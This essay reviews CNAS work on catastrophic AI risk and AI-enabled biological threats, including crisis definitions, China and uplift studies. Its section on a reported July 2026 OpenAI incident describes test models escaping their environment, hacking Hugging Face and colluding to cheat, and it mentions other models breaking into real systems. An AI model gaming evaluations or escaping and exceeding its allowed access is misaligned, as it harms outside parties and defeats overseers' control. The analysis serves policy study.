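# The Center for a New American Security on catastrophic AI risk and AI-enabled biological threats

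## The 2024 CNAS project and its definition of an AI catastrophe

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published two linked reports by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers on how artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to national crises. The first, *Catalyzing Crisis*, came out on June 11 and is a primer on AI catastrophes for national security officials. The second, on AI and biological threats, followed on August 13.

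Drexel and Withers call an event a catastrophe when it requires the highest levels of state response and the state at first cannot manage it, or manages it badly. This definition shapes which dangers they prioritize, and it differs considerably from the one California has since written into law.

### The authors, the project and its funding

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It describes itself as independent, bipartisan and nonprofit. Many of its people have moved into posts at the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House and the CIA, and the primer was intended for readers like them. Five weeks after its release, at CNAS's 2024 panel *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*, Drexel discussed the subject with staff from the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and a House committee.

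Both authors had backgrounds in policy. Drexel, then a fellow at CNAS, studied competition between the United States and China and had earlier worked for the UN's migration agency. He has since left CNAS. Withers, then a research assistant, had been a policy analyst in the New Zealand government. He still works at CNAS, on frontier AI.

The primer came out of a project on AI Safety and Stability, which CNAS launched on August 17, 2022 (CNAS, 2022), three months before ChatGPT. At first, its staff were thinking mostly about military AI, including systems that fail in unexpected ways and rival states whose choices make each other less safe. They set out to study how to prevent catastrophic AI failures, how the Defense Department could make its AI trustworthy, and how governments could steer AI by controlling computing hardware. The project is now called "AI Security and Stability". Its page,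 *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, lists five lines of work, including the risk of losing control of AI agents.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, funded the project, and Drexel and Withers thank it for supporting the primer. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* lists the first grant as $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022. Good Ventures also lists a later grant of $8,324,325 over three years. The project page now names the funder as Coefficient Giving, the new name Open Philanthropy announced on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

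Both grants fall under the funder's program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so the funder already took such risks seriously before Drexel and Withers wrote the primer. CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control, takes no institutional positions, and that its publications reflect "the views of their authors alone". The primer's definitions and recommendations therefore belong to Drexel and Withers, not to CNAS.

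### The debate after ChatGPT

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. It runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. CNAS (2023) had already used the term in advice to the White House to describe foundation models at the edge of both capability and risk. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer supervise its use or take it back.

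The prominent concerns in the public debate that followed were the harm AI was already doing, above all bias and discrimination, and the risk of human extinction. Concern about extinction reached well beyond specialists. Drexel and Withers cite a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future.

Meanwhile, companies and governments were starting to work on the risks in between. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety and security measures to a model's potential for catastrophic risk. OpenAI announced a Preparedness team for such risks in October. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the United Kingdom, affirming that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. Drexel and Withers feared that national security officials would overlook these intermediate risks, such as AI-assisted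 bioterrorism, nationwide financial meltdowns and unintended nuclear exchanges.

They also thought the vocabulary was confusing because people used "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. For example, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) uses "takeover catastrophe" for a case in which AI takes over the world and kills everyone.

Critics focused on AI's present harms have since raised an objection that partly applies to the primer. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that an unproven arms race and speculative claims about existential risk have become excuses for rushing AI into military use under lower safety standards than those long expected of nuclear systems. Drexel and Withers set existential risk aside but keep the idea of a race, presenting a better understanding of the risks as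 a way for the United States to "forge ahead with greater confidence".

### Four levels of crisis

Drexel and Withers sort crises by what a state has to do about them:

- An emergency sets off a local response.
- A disaster sets off a regional response.
- A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response. Its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and it causes large losses of life or economic vitality.
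- An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond, and would end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

The first three levels resemble a classification that emergency managers already use. Savitt and Montano, in *Not All Disasters Are Disasters*, illustrate it with a 2020 car pileup in Chicago (an emergency), the 2011 Joplin tornado (a disaster), and Hurricane Katrina and the levee failure (a catastrophe). They say the levels differ in kind as well as in size. Local services handle an emergency with existing plans. In a disaster, more organizations respond and help arrives from outside. In a catastrophe, the plans are no longer enough, responders have to improvise, and outside help is necessary but slow to arrive.

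An epidemic can pass through every level of the scale. If a few dozen people in one town fall ill, and the local health department traces their contacts while the local hospital treats them, the outbreak is an emergency. It becomes a disaster if it spreads across several counties, the hospitals fill up, and regional authorities have to move patients, staff and supplies.

The early handling of COVID-19 closely fits the primer's phrase "initially unmanageable or mismanaged." LoBianco recounts that people first mistook it for a more familiar kind of outbreak, which helped it spread around the world. More than a million people died in the United States. Savitt and Montano note that, for the first time, every state and local emergency management agency was responding at once, so no unaffected neighbors could send help. They conclude that the pandemic is best classified as a catastrophe, although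 an odd one, since it lasted for years and left local leadership mostly intact.

COVID-19 was far from the top of the scale, since governments kept functioning throughout it and distributed vaccines. An existential epidemic would have to overwhelm every government's response and leave civilization unable to recover.

### A definition that depends on the state

Because the scale measures an event against the state that faces it, the same event can rank at different levels in different countries. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the example of an AI-enabled attack that strikes many regions of the United States at once. The country usually handles a regional crisis by sending in responders from unharmed regions, so such an attack could leave too little help to go around. Sweden and Taiwan have comprehensive civil defense programs that prepare citizens for this situation. The same attack might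 therefore be a catastrophe for the United States but only a disaster for Sweden, even with the same losses per capita.

Competence matters as well as capacity. During COVID-19, as Savitt and Montano describe, Maine issued stay-at-home orders and mask mandates while North Dakota let businesses stay open and required no masks. Under the primer's definition, mismanagement of this or any other sort can help turn an event into a catastrophe. (It is also part of why Drexel and Withers expect China to be a likely source of AI catastrophes.)

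Defining a catastrophe partly by the response to it is useful for government planning, because officials can lower catastrophic risk either by making the event less likely or by getting better at responding. But nobody can classify an event with confidence until they have seen how well the response went. A company that wants to know whether its next model poses a catastrophic risk would first have to predict how well the authorities would respond. The definition also gives no figure for "large-scale" losses.

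California enacted SB 53, a law on the transparency of frontier AI developers, on September 29, 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and from information that people could find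 in much the same form without a foundation model.

Each definition covers events that the other leaves out. A chemical attack in which a model gave expert help and 60 people were seriously injured would clearly count under California's SB 53. But a large city with support from its region could probably manage it, so it would be an emergency or a disaster on the primer's scale. Drexel and Withers include financial meltdowns among their catastrophes, but a market crash that began with faulty AI trading and wiped out a large part of the country's savings would not count under SB 53 unless a frontier model had done something like theft or had slipped out of control. The primer also lists an accidental exchange of fire that starts in a military command system, which SB 53 would probably exclude as lawful federal activity.

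A numerical threshold is useful because a company can apply it before releasing a model, but the number itself is a political choice. One California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, and another gives the threshold of 50 that became law.

Counting losses and grading the response may conflict less than this suggests. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The paper's footnote matches this level to SB 53 and to the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief. A government can therefore decide beforehand what losses will trigger its highest response. Drexel and Withers's definition would be easier to use with such figures,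 even if each country had to set its own.

### Catastrophe before extinction

Drexel and Withers put catastrophic risks ahead of existential ones for three reasons. Catastrophic risks are less speculative, and the AI capabilities that could cause them are closer to development. Many are also variants of dangers the US government already treats as priorities, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial collapse. In its press release, CNAS (2024) added that catastrophic risks are more likely than existential ones.

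The third reason seems the strongest. An official who worries about AI-assisted bioterrorism can turn to existing bioterrorism agencies and plans, whereas no department has experience with the end of civilization. Likelihood is less decisive than it appears, because the attention a risk deserves also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A small chance of losing everyone can outweigh a larger chance of losing thousands.

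People who want policymakers to address extinction risk now also argue from uncertainty. CNAS itself carries a version of this argument on its website, in The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nobody knows whether AI that matches or exceeds human experts across the board is possible, or whether people could control or survive it. Such a system might improve itself so fast that people would not notice the change until it was over. *Look Before We Leap* concludes that this ignorance "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions against the worst outcomes.

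The primer's scale lends this argument some support. If no state can respond to an existential event, preparing a response is useless and governments have to act beforehand. Drexel and Withers could answer that precautions need a target, and that the same commentary concedes no one knows how to define artificial general intelligence. They could also say that work on catastrophes indirectly addresses extinction. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) describes hazards that exceed a society's capacity to cope and set off cascades, up to global and existential catastrophe, and it names AI as one of the two processes most able to amplify other hazards. Stopping a cascade early would serve both aims, though it would not help much against an AI system that gave no early warning.

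The second reason is now somewhat weaker. In June 2024, Drexel and Withers wrote that current AI did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one domain, at least not obviously. CNAS now describes leading systems as on the verge of overtaking human experts in mathematics, coding and science. Withers's later work reflects this change. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report on how the federal government should prepare for AI incidents, lists a potential loss of control alongside automated cyberattacks and biological risks as demanding officials' serious attention. The report still focuses on incidents that a government can detect and contain, so the order of priorities has not changed, but the gap between the two kinds of risk looks smaller than it did in 2024.

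### Keeping the two terms apart

In the primer's first recommendation, Drexel and Withers ask AI companies, government officials and journalists to use the terms "catastrophic risks" and "existential risks" more precisely and to distinguish clearly between them. The Homeland Security Digital Library relayed the request for precise terms in its summary, *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security*.

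Federal usage already made a similar distinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. In their report under that act for the research organization RAND, Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) reserve "existential" for human extinction and define a "global catastrophic risk" as one that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. That threshold is far higher than the primer's, which a crisis in a single country can meet.

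California's SB 53, by contrast, sets a minimum level of harm for "catastrophic risk" but no maximum, and has no separate term for extinction. The term would cover a model that evaded its developer's control and seriously injured 51 people, as well as one that evaded control and killed everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report for policymakers and others, drops the distinction between catastrophic and existential risks and refers to "global risks". Researchers have not settled the distinction either. The literature review in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found the sorting of risks into the two categories "fairly subjective".

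Even Withers has not kept to the scale. Egan and colleagues, including Withers, warn of "an AI-driven disaster" in their summary and "a catastrophic incident" in their introduction, apparently meaning the same sort of event. The primer's request has had little visible effect, and the larger confusion is now over the word "catastrophic" itself. A federal official who reads a company's assessment under SB 53 may be looking at a "catastrophic" risk to a few dozen people, while the official's own department uses the word for a setback to civilization.

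## How the primer explains AI catastrophes, and what it asks governments to do

Drexel and Withers draw on research from several fields to list 22 issues that could contribute to an AI catastrophe, grouped under four "dimensions" of AI safety. They do not try to predict particular catastrophes. They expect the risks to depend on how people build AI into important systems, a process that had barely begun in 2024. They take most of their terms from machine learning and the study of industrial accidents, where the meanings are fairly settled.

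### The four dimensions

The dimension of new capabilities covers dangers that come from what AI can do. A capability is emergent if it appears as developers scale up a model and they neither designed nor predicted it. It is latent if the model already has it but nobody has drawn it out yet, for example by prompting the model differently, connecting it to other tools or training it a little further. Both kinds make safety tests less reassuring, because testers can miss abilities they didn't think to look for. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023), a Foreign Affairs article that Drexel wrote with a CNAS colleague a year before the primer, gives the example of drug researchers who adjusted a fairly simple AI system, which then generated 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours.

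Technical safety challenges are ways the AI itself fails. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the goal's purpose. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated system issues a thousand warnings at 90 percent confidence, about 900 of them are real. A badly calibrated system can be more dangerous than a merely inaccurate one, because its users cannot tell when to doubt it.

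The third dimension is the integration of AI into complex systems, which include the people who operate them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The lumberjack effect, named for the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall", is that more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators less practiced and attentive, so they cope worse when the automation fails. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on one another with so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interacting trading algorithms temporarily wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling central to the study of accidents. A RAND paper on advanced AI opens with his remark that complexity and coupling, added to catastrophe, make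 "something that is fairly new in the world".

Finally, the conditions in which developers build an AI system affect how much care they take. Competition between companies or countries can lead developers to shorten testing. In a weak safety culture, staff do not report problems or managers do not act on reports. Drexel and Withers also list underinvestment in safety research and society's resilience to shocks.

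The primer's dimensions are factors that contribute to a catastrophe, and a single event can involve all of them. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead sorted catastrophic AI risks by their source (malicious use, an AI race, organizational accidents and rogue AIs).

Drexel and Withers think the issues are most likely to lead to catastrophe in combination. For example, an accidental weapons exchange, one of the possible catastrophes they list, could begin when an AI early-warning system meets conditions absent from its training data and reports an attack with far too much confidence. The officer on duty has learned to trust the system and passes the warning on. Leaders have only minutes to respond, and their military deployed the system early because a rival was building one. Better calibration, a more skeptical officer or another hour to check could each have prevented the exchange.

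The primer's account of accidents is plausible, though nobody can yet test it against an actual AI catastrophe. It applies less well to deliberate attacks, because a group that wants to kill many people may need only one sufficiently dangerous capability, and an AI system that works as intended would serve that group best.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for their skill at cyberattacks had left an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most powerful public model, and a more powerful unreleased one, and they ran without the guardrails that might normally limit such attacks. The models correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the answers to the test and tried to get them.

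Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan analyzed the incident six days later in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). They do not use the primer's four dimensions, but this report applies them to the incident. Three fit well and one fits loosely.

The models had a dangerous capability, since they found previously unknown software flaws and used them to move between systems. Their cooperation may also count as emergent. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had collaborated on a message board to cheat, and around 700 had taken part in the attack.

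The technical failure was specification gaming, because the models looked for the answers instead of solving the problems. OpenAI describes their actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test.

The integration dimension fits less well, because nobody had put these models in charge of a bank or a power grid. But the supposedly isolated environment had a route to the internet through OpenAI's internal network, so a failed test at OpenAI led to a break-in at another company. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

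As for the conditions of development, OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. The day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Axios, 2026). This suggests a weak safety culture, though it is harder to tell whether competition was the reason.

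The incident supports the idea that failures combine. The break-in would probably not have happened if OpenAI had kept its usual guardrails on, sealed the environment properly or stopped the evaluation in May. However, the incident was far from a catastrophe and hardly qualifies as an emergency, the lowest level on the primer's scale. The models reached limited internal datasets and some credentials. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, fixed the flaws and reported the matter to law enforcement.

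Scanlon and Egan read it mainly as a case of misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursued objectives in ways their deployers never intended. In a simpler example they give, a model tasked with preventing sorting errors in a list deleted the whole list. They also cite METR's finding that, on its hardest tasks, at least one in six successful completions by frontier models involved cheating. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, every frontier model cheated or tried to.

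Scanlon and Egan also worry about incidents that companies don't disclose. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face described it publicly. Companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own systems, so the public may have seen only "the tip of the iceberg". Scanlon and Egan are cautious about competition, saying that racing "could" discourage companies from investing enough in alignment, at a time when leading US companies are projected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in a year.

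### Are AI catastrophes more likely to come from China?

Drexel and Withers call the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. They attribute that likelihood to the Communist Party's efforts to accelerate AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents.

Drexel and Kelley made this case at greater length in 2023. They argue that a challenger usually takes more risks than an established leader, and as an example of haste they cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialization drive, in which an estimated 30 million people starved. To illustrate poor crisis management, they recount how China's government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health mechanisms meant to prevent a repeat. In the winter of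 2019–20, it still took weeks to acknowledge that COVID-19 spread between people, and by then seven million people had traveled out of Wuhan.

The primer argues that censorship leads to "disaster amnesia", in which citizens who never hear about accidents cannot demand reform and stay optimistic about new technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

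Most of this evidence is about how badly an accident in China would go, not how often one would start there. That still matters for the primer's claim, because a poor response is part of what makes an event a catastrophe under its definition. The American record on COVID-19 is not reassuring either. The argument about haste bears most directly on how accidents begin, but its contrast between China and the United States has weakened. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an AI race, with the previous administration's rules "removed in service of speed". Drexel and Kelley conceded that the United States, as the leader in new AI capabilities, faced "a high risk of costly failures".

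The escapes made public in 2026 involved models from American companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. CNN (2026) reported a similar intrusion by a Meta model, and The Indian Express (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

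Chinese developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them. If Drexel and Withers are right about censorship, a lack of reports from China is to be expected, so it is at most weak evidence against their view, and it doesn't support their view either. An escape that damaged a foreign company would be harder to conceal than one that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, but slow disclosure also happens outside China. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age (2026) reported that the Australian government was not informed until September.

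The evidence that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously has also grown stronger since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found a growing number of research papers, public statements and government documents that treated AI safety as urgent. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the creation of a Chinese counterpart to the Western safety institutes, which faces substantial obstacles at home. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that on November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month Qiushi (2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

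This fits poorly with the "blithe attitude" that Drexel and Kelley describe. They anticipated the objection and answered that much Chinese AI regulation exists to keep companies obedient and competitive. Drexel repeated the point in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which calls China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk. A promised law is weak evidence of what engineers do, but so are the published safety policies of American companies, which did not prevent the escapes of 2026.

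Chinese AI could also cause a catastrophe that begins outside China. In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems as open-weight models. Someone in another country could misuse one of these models, and Chinese censorship and crisis management would then have little effect on the outcome. So far, the case that an accident in China would be severe is stronger than the case that one is likely. The companies with the most capable models are American, and they look like the more probable source of the next serious failure.

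### What became of the recommendations

Drexel and Withers asked agencies including the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security to study more holistically what happens when AI enters high-risk fields such as biosecurity, finance, nuclear command and critical infrastructure. They meant this work to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025.

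Some of the work continued in another form under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with other agencies. But these evaluations mostly measure what models can do, while the primer also covers what happens after a bank or a military command starts to rely on them. Researchers outside government have studied some of this. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) examines how AI could shift the balance between cyberattackers and defenders, and the Federation of American Scientists has studied AI across biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions.

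The primer also recommended that the government plan for AI catastrophes abroad that might affect the United States, and make the country more resilient to them. Progress has been patchy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises on AI incidents in 2024, and under the AI Action Plan, agencies are to add AI to their cyber incident playbooks. But Egan and colleagues note that the national cyber incident response plan had gone eight years without a substantive revision, and that a draft update from late 2024 was still not final in November 2025. In early 2025 the administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major breaches. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, were still arguing for comprehensive emergency protocols.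 These efforts would help with an incident from any country, but they do not amount to a plan for catastrophes that start overseas.

The national security community, at least, seems to have become more concerned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts who responded to its survey put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of US leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

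Internationally, Drexel and Withers wanted the United States and its allies to build on existing efforts to set norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) considers the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI. The clearest success came in November 2024, five months after the primer, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification and covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still give a false warning to the people making that decision.

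Drexel had grown more pessimistic about diplomacy by April 2025. *Promethean Rivalry* rates the potential for US–China cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", though that is the highest rating among its four areas of competition. It recommends continuing work on military and nuclear norms and pursuing AI safety more discreetly. With other countries, it recommends that American diplomats talk less about risks, because developing countries tend to hear such talk as an attempt to hold them back. China has courted these countries with a different message, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

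Drexel's main advice in 2025 was to extend the American lead as far as possible. This is hard to reconcile with the primer, which lists geopolitical competition among the conditions that make AI dangerous. Drexel answers that the race is already under way, and that near-parity with an uncooperative China would lower standards more than a large American lead would. A large lead might well give American developers time to be careful, but they would use it that way only if they were not also racing one another. The AI Now Institute, which cites Drexel and Kelley's article, also disputes the presumption that AI will deliver the expected advantage over China.

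### The advice recast for the Trump administration

Egan and colleagues wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* in November 2025 for an administration that regarded regulation as a threat to American AI. The title echoes Vice President JD Vance, who had warned in Paris in February that too much restriction would mean "paralyzing" the technology. The report's central argument is that managing risk would help the United States compete, a point the primer had already made.

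The primer's main example is nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but after that accident and the one at Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Egan and colleagues fear that one major AI incident could provoke a similar backlash. They also criticize the European Union's AI rules at length.

The recommendations also changed. The primer recommended that agencies study particular fields, while the nine recommendations of 2025 aim to give the government three general abilities: to notice emerging risks, to change policy quickly, and to respond to incidents. This makes sense if, as Drexel and Withers themselves had suggested, nobody can foresee which catastrophe is coming. The drawback is that the nine include no study of how a sector such as finance or nuclear command is coming to depend on AI.

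Egan and colleagues are more specific than the primer about institutions. They would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and have officials prepare policy playbooks for different scenarios. They would also create an AI Security Review Board to investigate incidents. An earlier cybersecurity board had part-time members, could not demand evidence, and completed only three major investigations, so the new board would have full-time members and could issue subpoenas.

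They are also more hopeful than Drexel about talking to China. They propose a dialogue among officials, academics and companies on how to respond to AI incidents, and note that after Chernobyl the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on assistance in nuclear accidents.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* asks officials to plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements with companies prove inadequate. Eight months later, after the Hugging Face break-in, Scanlon and Egan called for mandatory incident reporting outright and pointed to the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They also asked the White House to extend Executive Order 14409, its existing framework for AI oversight, to powerful models that companies use only internally, like one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

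## The biological threat assessment and the evidence since

In CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), Drexel and Withers apply the primer's four dimensions to biology. They begin with the people who might cause a biological catastrophe, because AI would help some of them far more than others.

### Who might cause a biological catastrophe

Drexel and Withers think policymakers have underestimated the danger from well-meaning scientists. The number of high-risk laboratories is growing, and dangerous incidents in them are becoming more frequent. They add that COVID-19 may have started with such an incident, but they don't take a side.

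Some states, above all the Soviet Union, have pursued biological weapons on a large scale, and the State Department has concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. But a contagious disease is hard to aim and can spread back to the attacker's own army or population. Drexel and Withers therefore consider a large biological attack by a state unlikely in the near term.

Nonstate actors, from lone individuals to apocalyptic groups, have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, but with limited success because the weapons are hard to make and use. Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate hearing in September 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls".

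A state can already hire experts, so AI would help it mainly by making biological weapons more precise. A small group usually lacks expertise, and good instructions from AI could make up for some of that. Drexel and Withers consider this help to small groups the most pressing possibility. They also worry about accidents in automated laboratories, and about companies and countries that cut corners as they compete in biotechnology.

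Most later research has followed the same priority and tested novices, leaving out people with training. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 in which scientists used its Claude models for risky biological research.

### The verdict of August 2024

Drexel and Withers concluded that AI could in theory make biological catastrophes much more likely and more severe, but that its effect so far had been "marginal". Their evidence was about uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. They cited two 2023 works that had raised the concern, one by Anthropic and one by Emily Soice and colleagues, as well as two controlled studies from January 2024.

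RAND ran one of the controlled studies, a red-team exercise in which teams posing as malicious nonstate actors planned a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI ran the other study, with 100 participants, and found at most a mild, nonsignificant improvement in accuracy from GPT-4.

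Both studies were small, tested models from 2023, and asked for answers or plans without sending anyone into a laboratory. "Marginal" was a fair reading of this evidence, though small studies can easily miss a modest effect. Drexel and Withers expected the picture to change and named four capabilities to watch:

- how well foundation models can give instructions for advanced biological experiments
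- how far cloud labs, which carry out experiments that customers order remotely, and laboratory automation reduce the need for skill
- research into why some people are genetically more susceptible to infectious diseases
- precise engineering of viruses

### Instructions from foundation models

Biological experiments often fail, and somebody has to work out why before trying again. Drexel and Withers were particularly concerned that AI could help with this troubleshooting and so speed up each round of trial and error.

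*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of whether such help works in practice. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Everyone had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

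Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

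The range is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish the core sequence. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results make a very large effect unlikely for these models and users, but are compatible with a modest one.

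The outcome surprised most experts and forecasters, according to a post by a METR researcher who worked on the trial (METR, 2026). Some of them lowered their estimates of the risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

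### Questions and written plans

AI looks far more helpful with tasks done on a computer. METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, the ability that had worried Drexel and Withers.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where the comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of them.

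Developers also test whether their models help people write plans. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that participants with Beam scored lower than those with Kimi K3. This is some evidence that releasing Beam adds little to what people can already get, but it doesn't show whether both models are dangerous, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

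These tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks now provide little information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. A few years ago, a developer could cite poor scores as a sign of safety. Models now beat experts on most of the tests, and METR argues that high scores alone cannot establish how dangerous a model is.

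### How the results fit together

A model that beats virologists at troubleshooting may not help a beginner in the laboratory, because experts write the benchmark questions and know which details to include. A novice may not notice the detail that matters, or may describe it badly, and often cannot tell when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Video shows what to do with one's hands better than text does.

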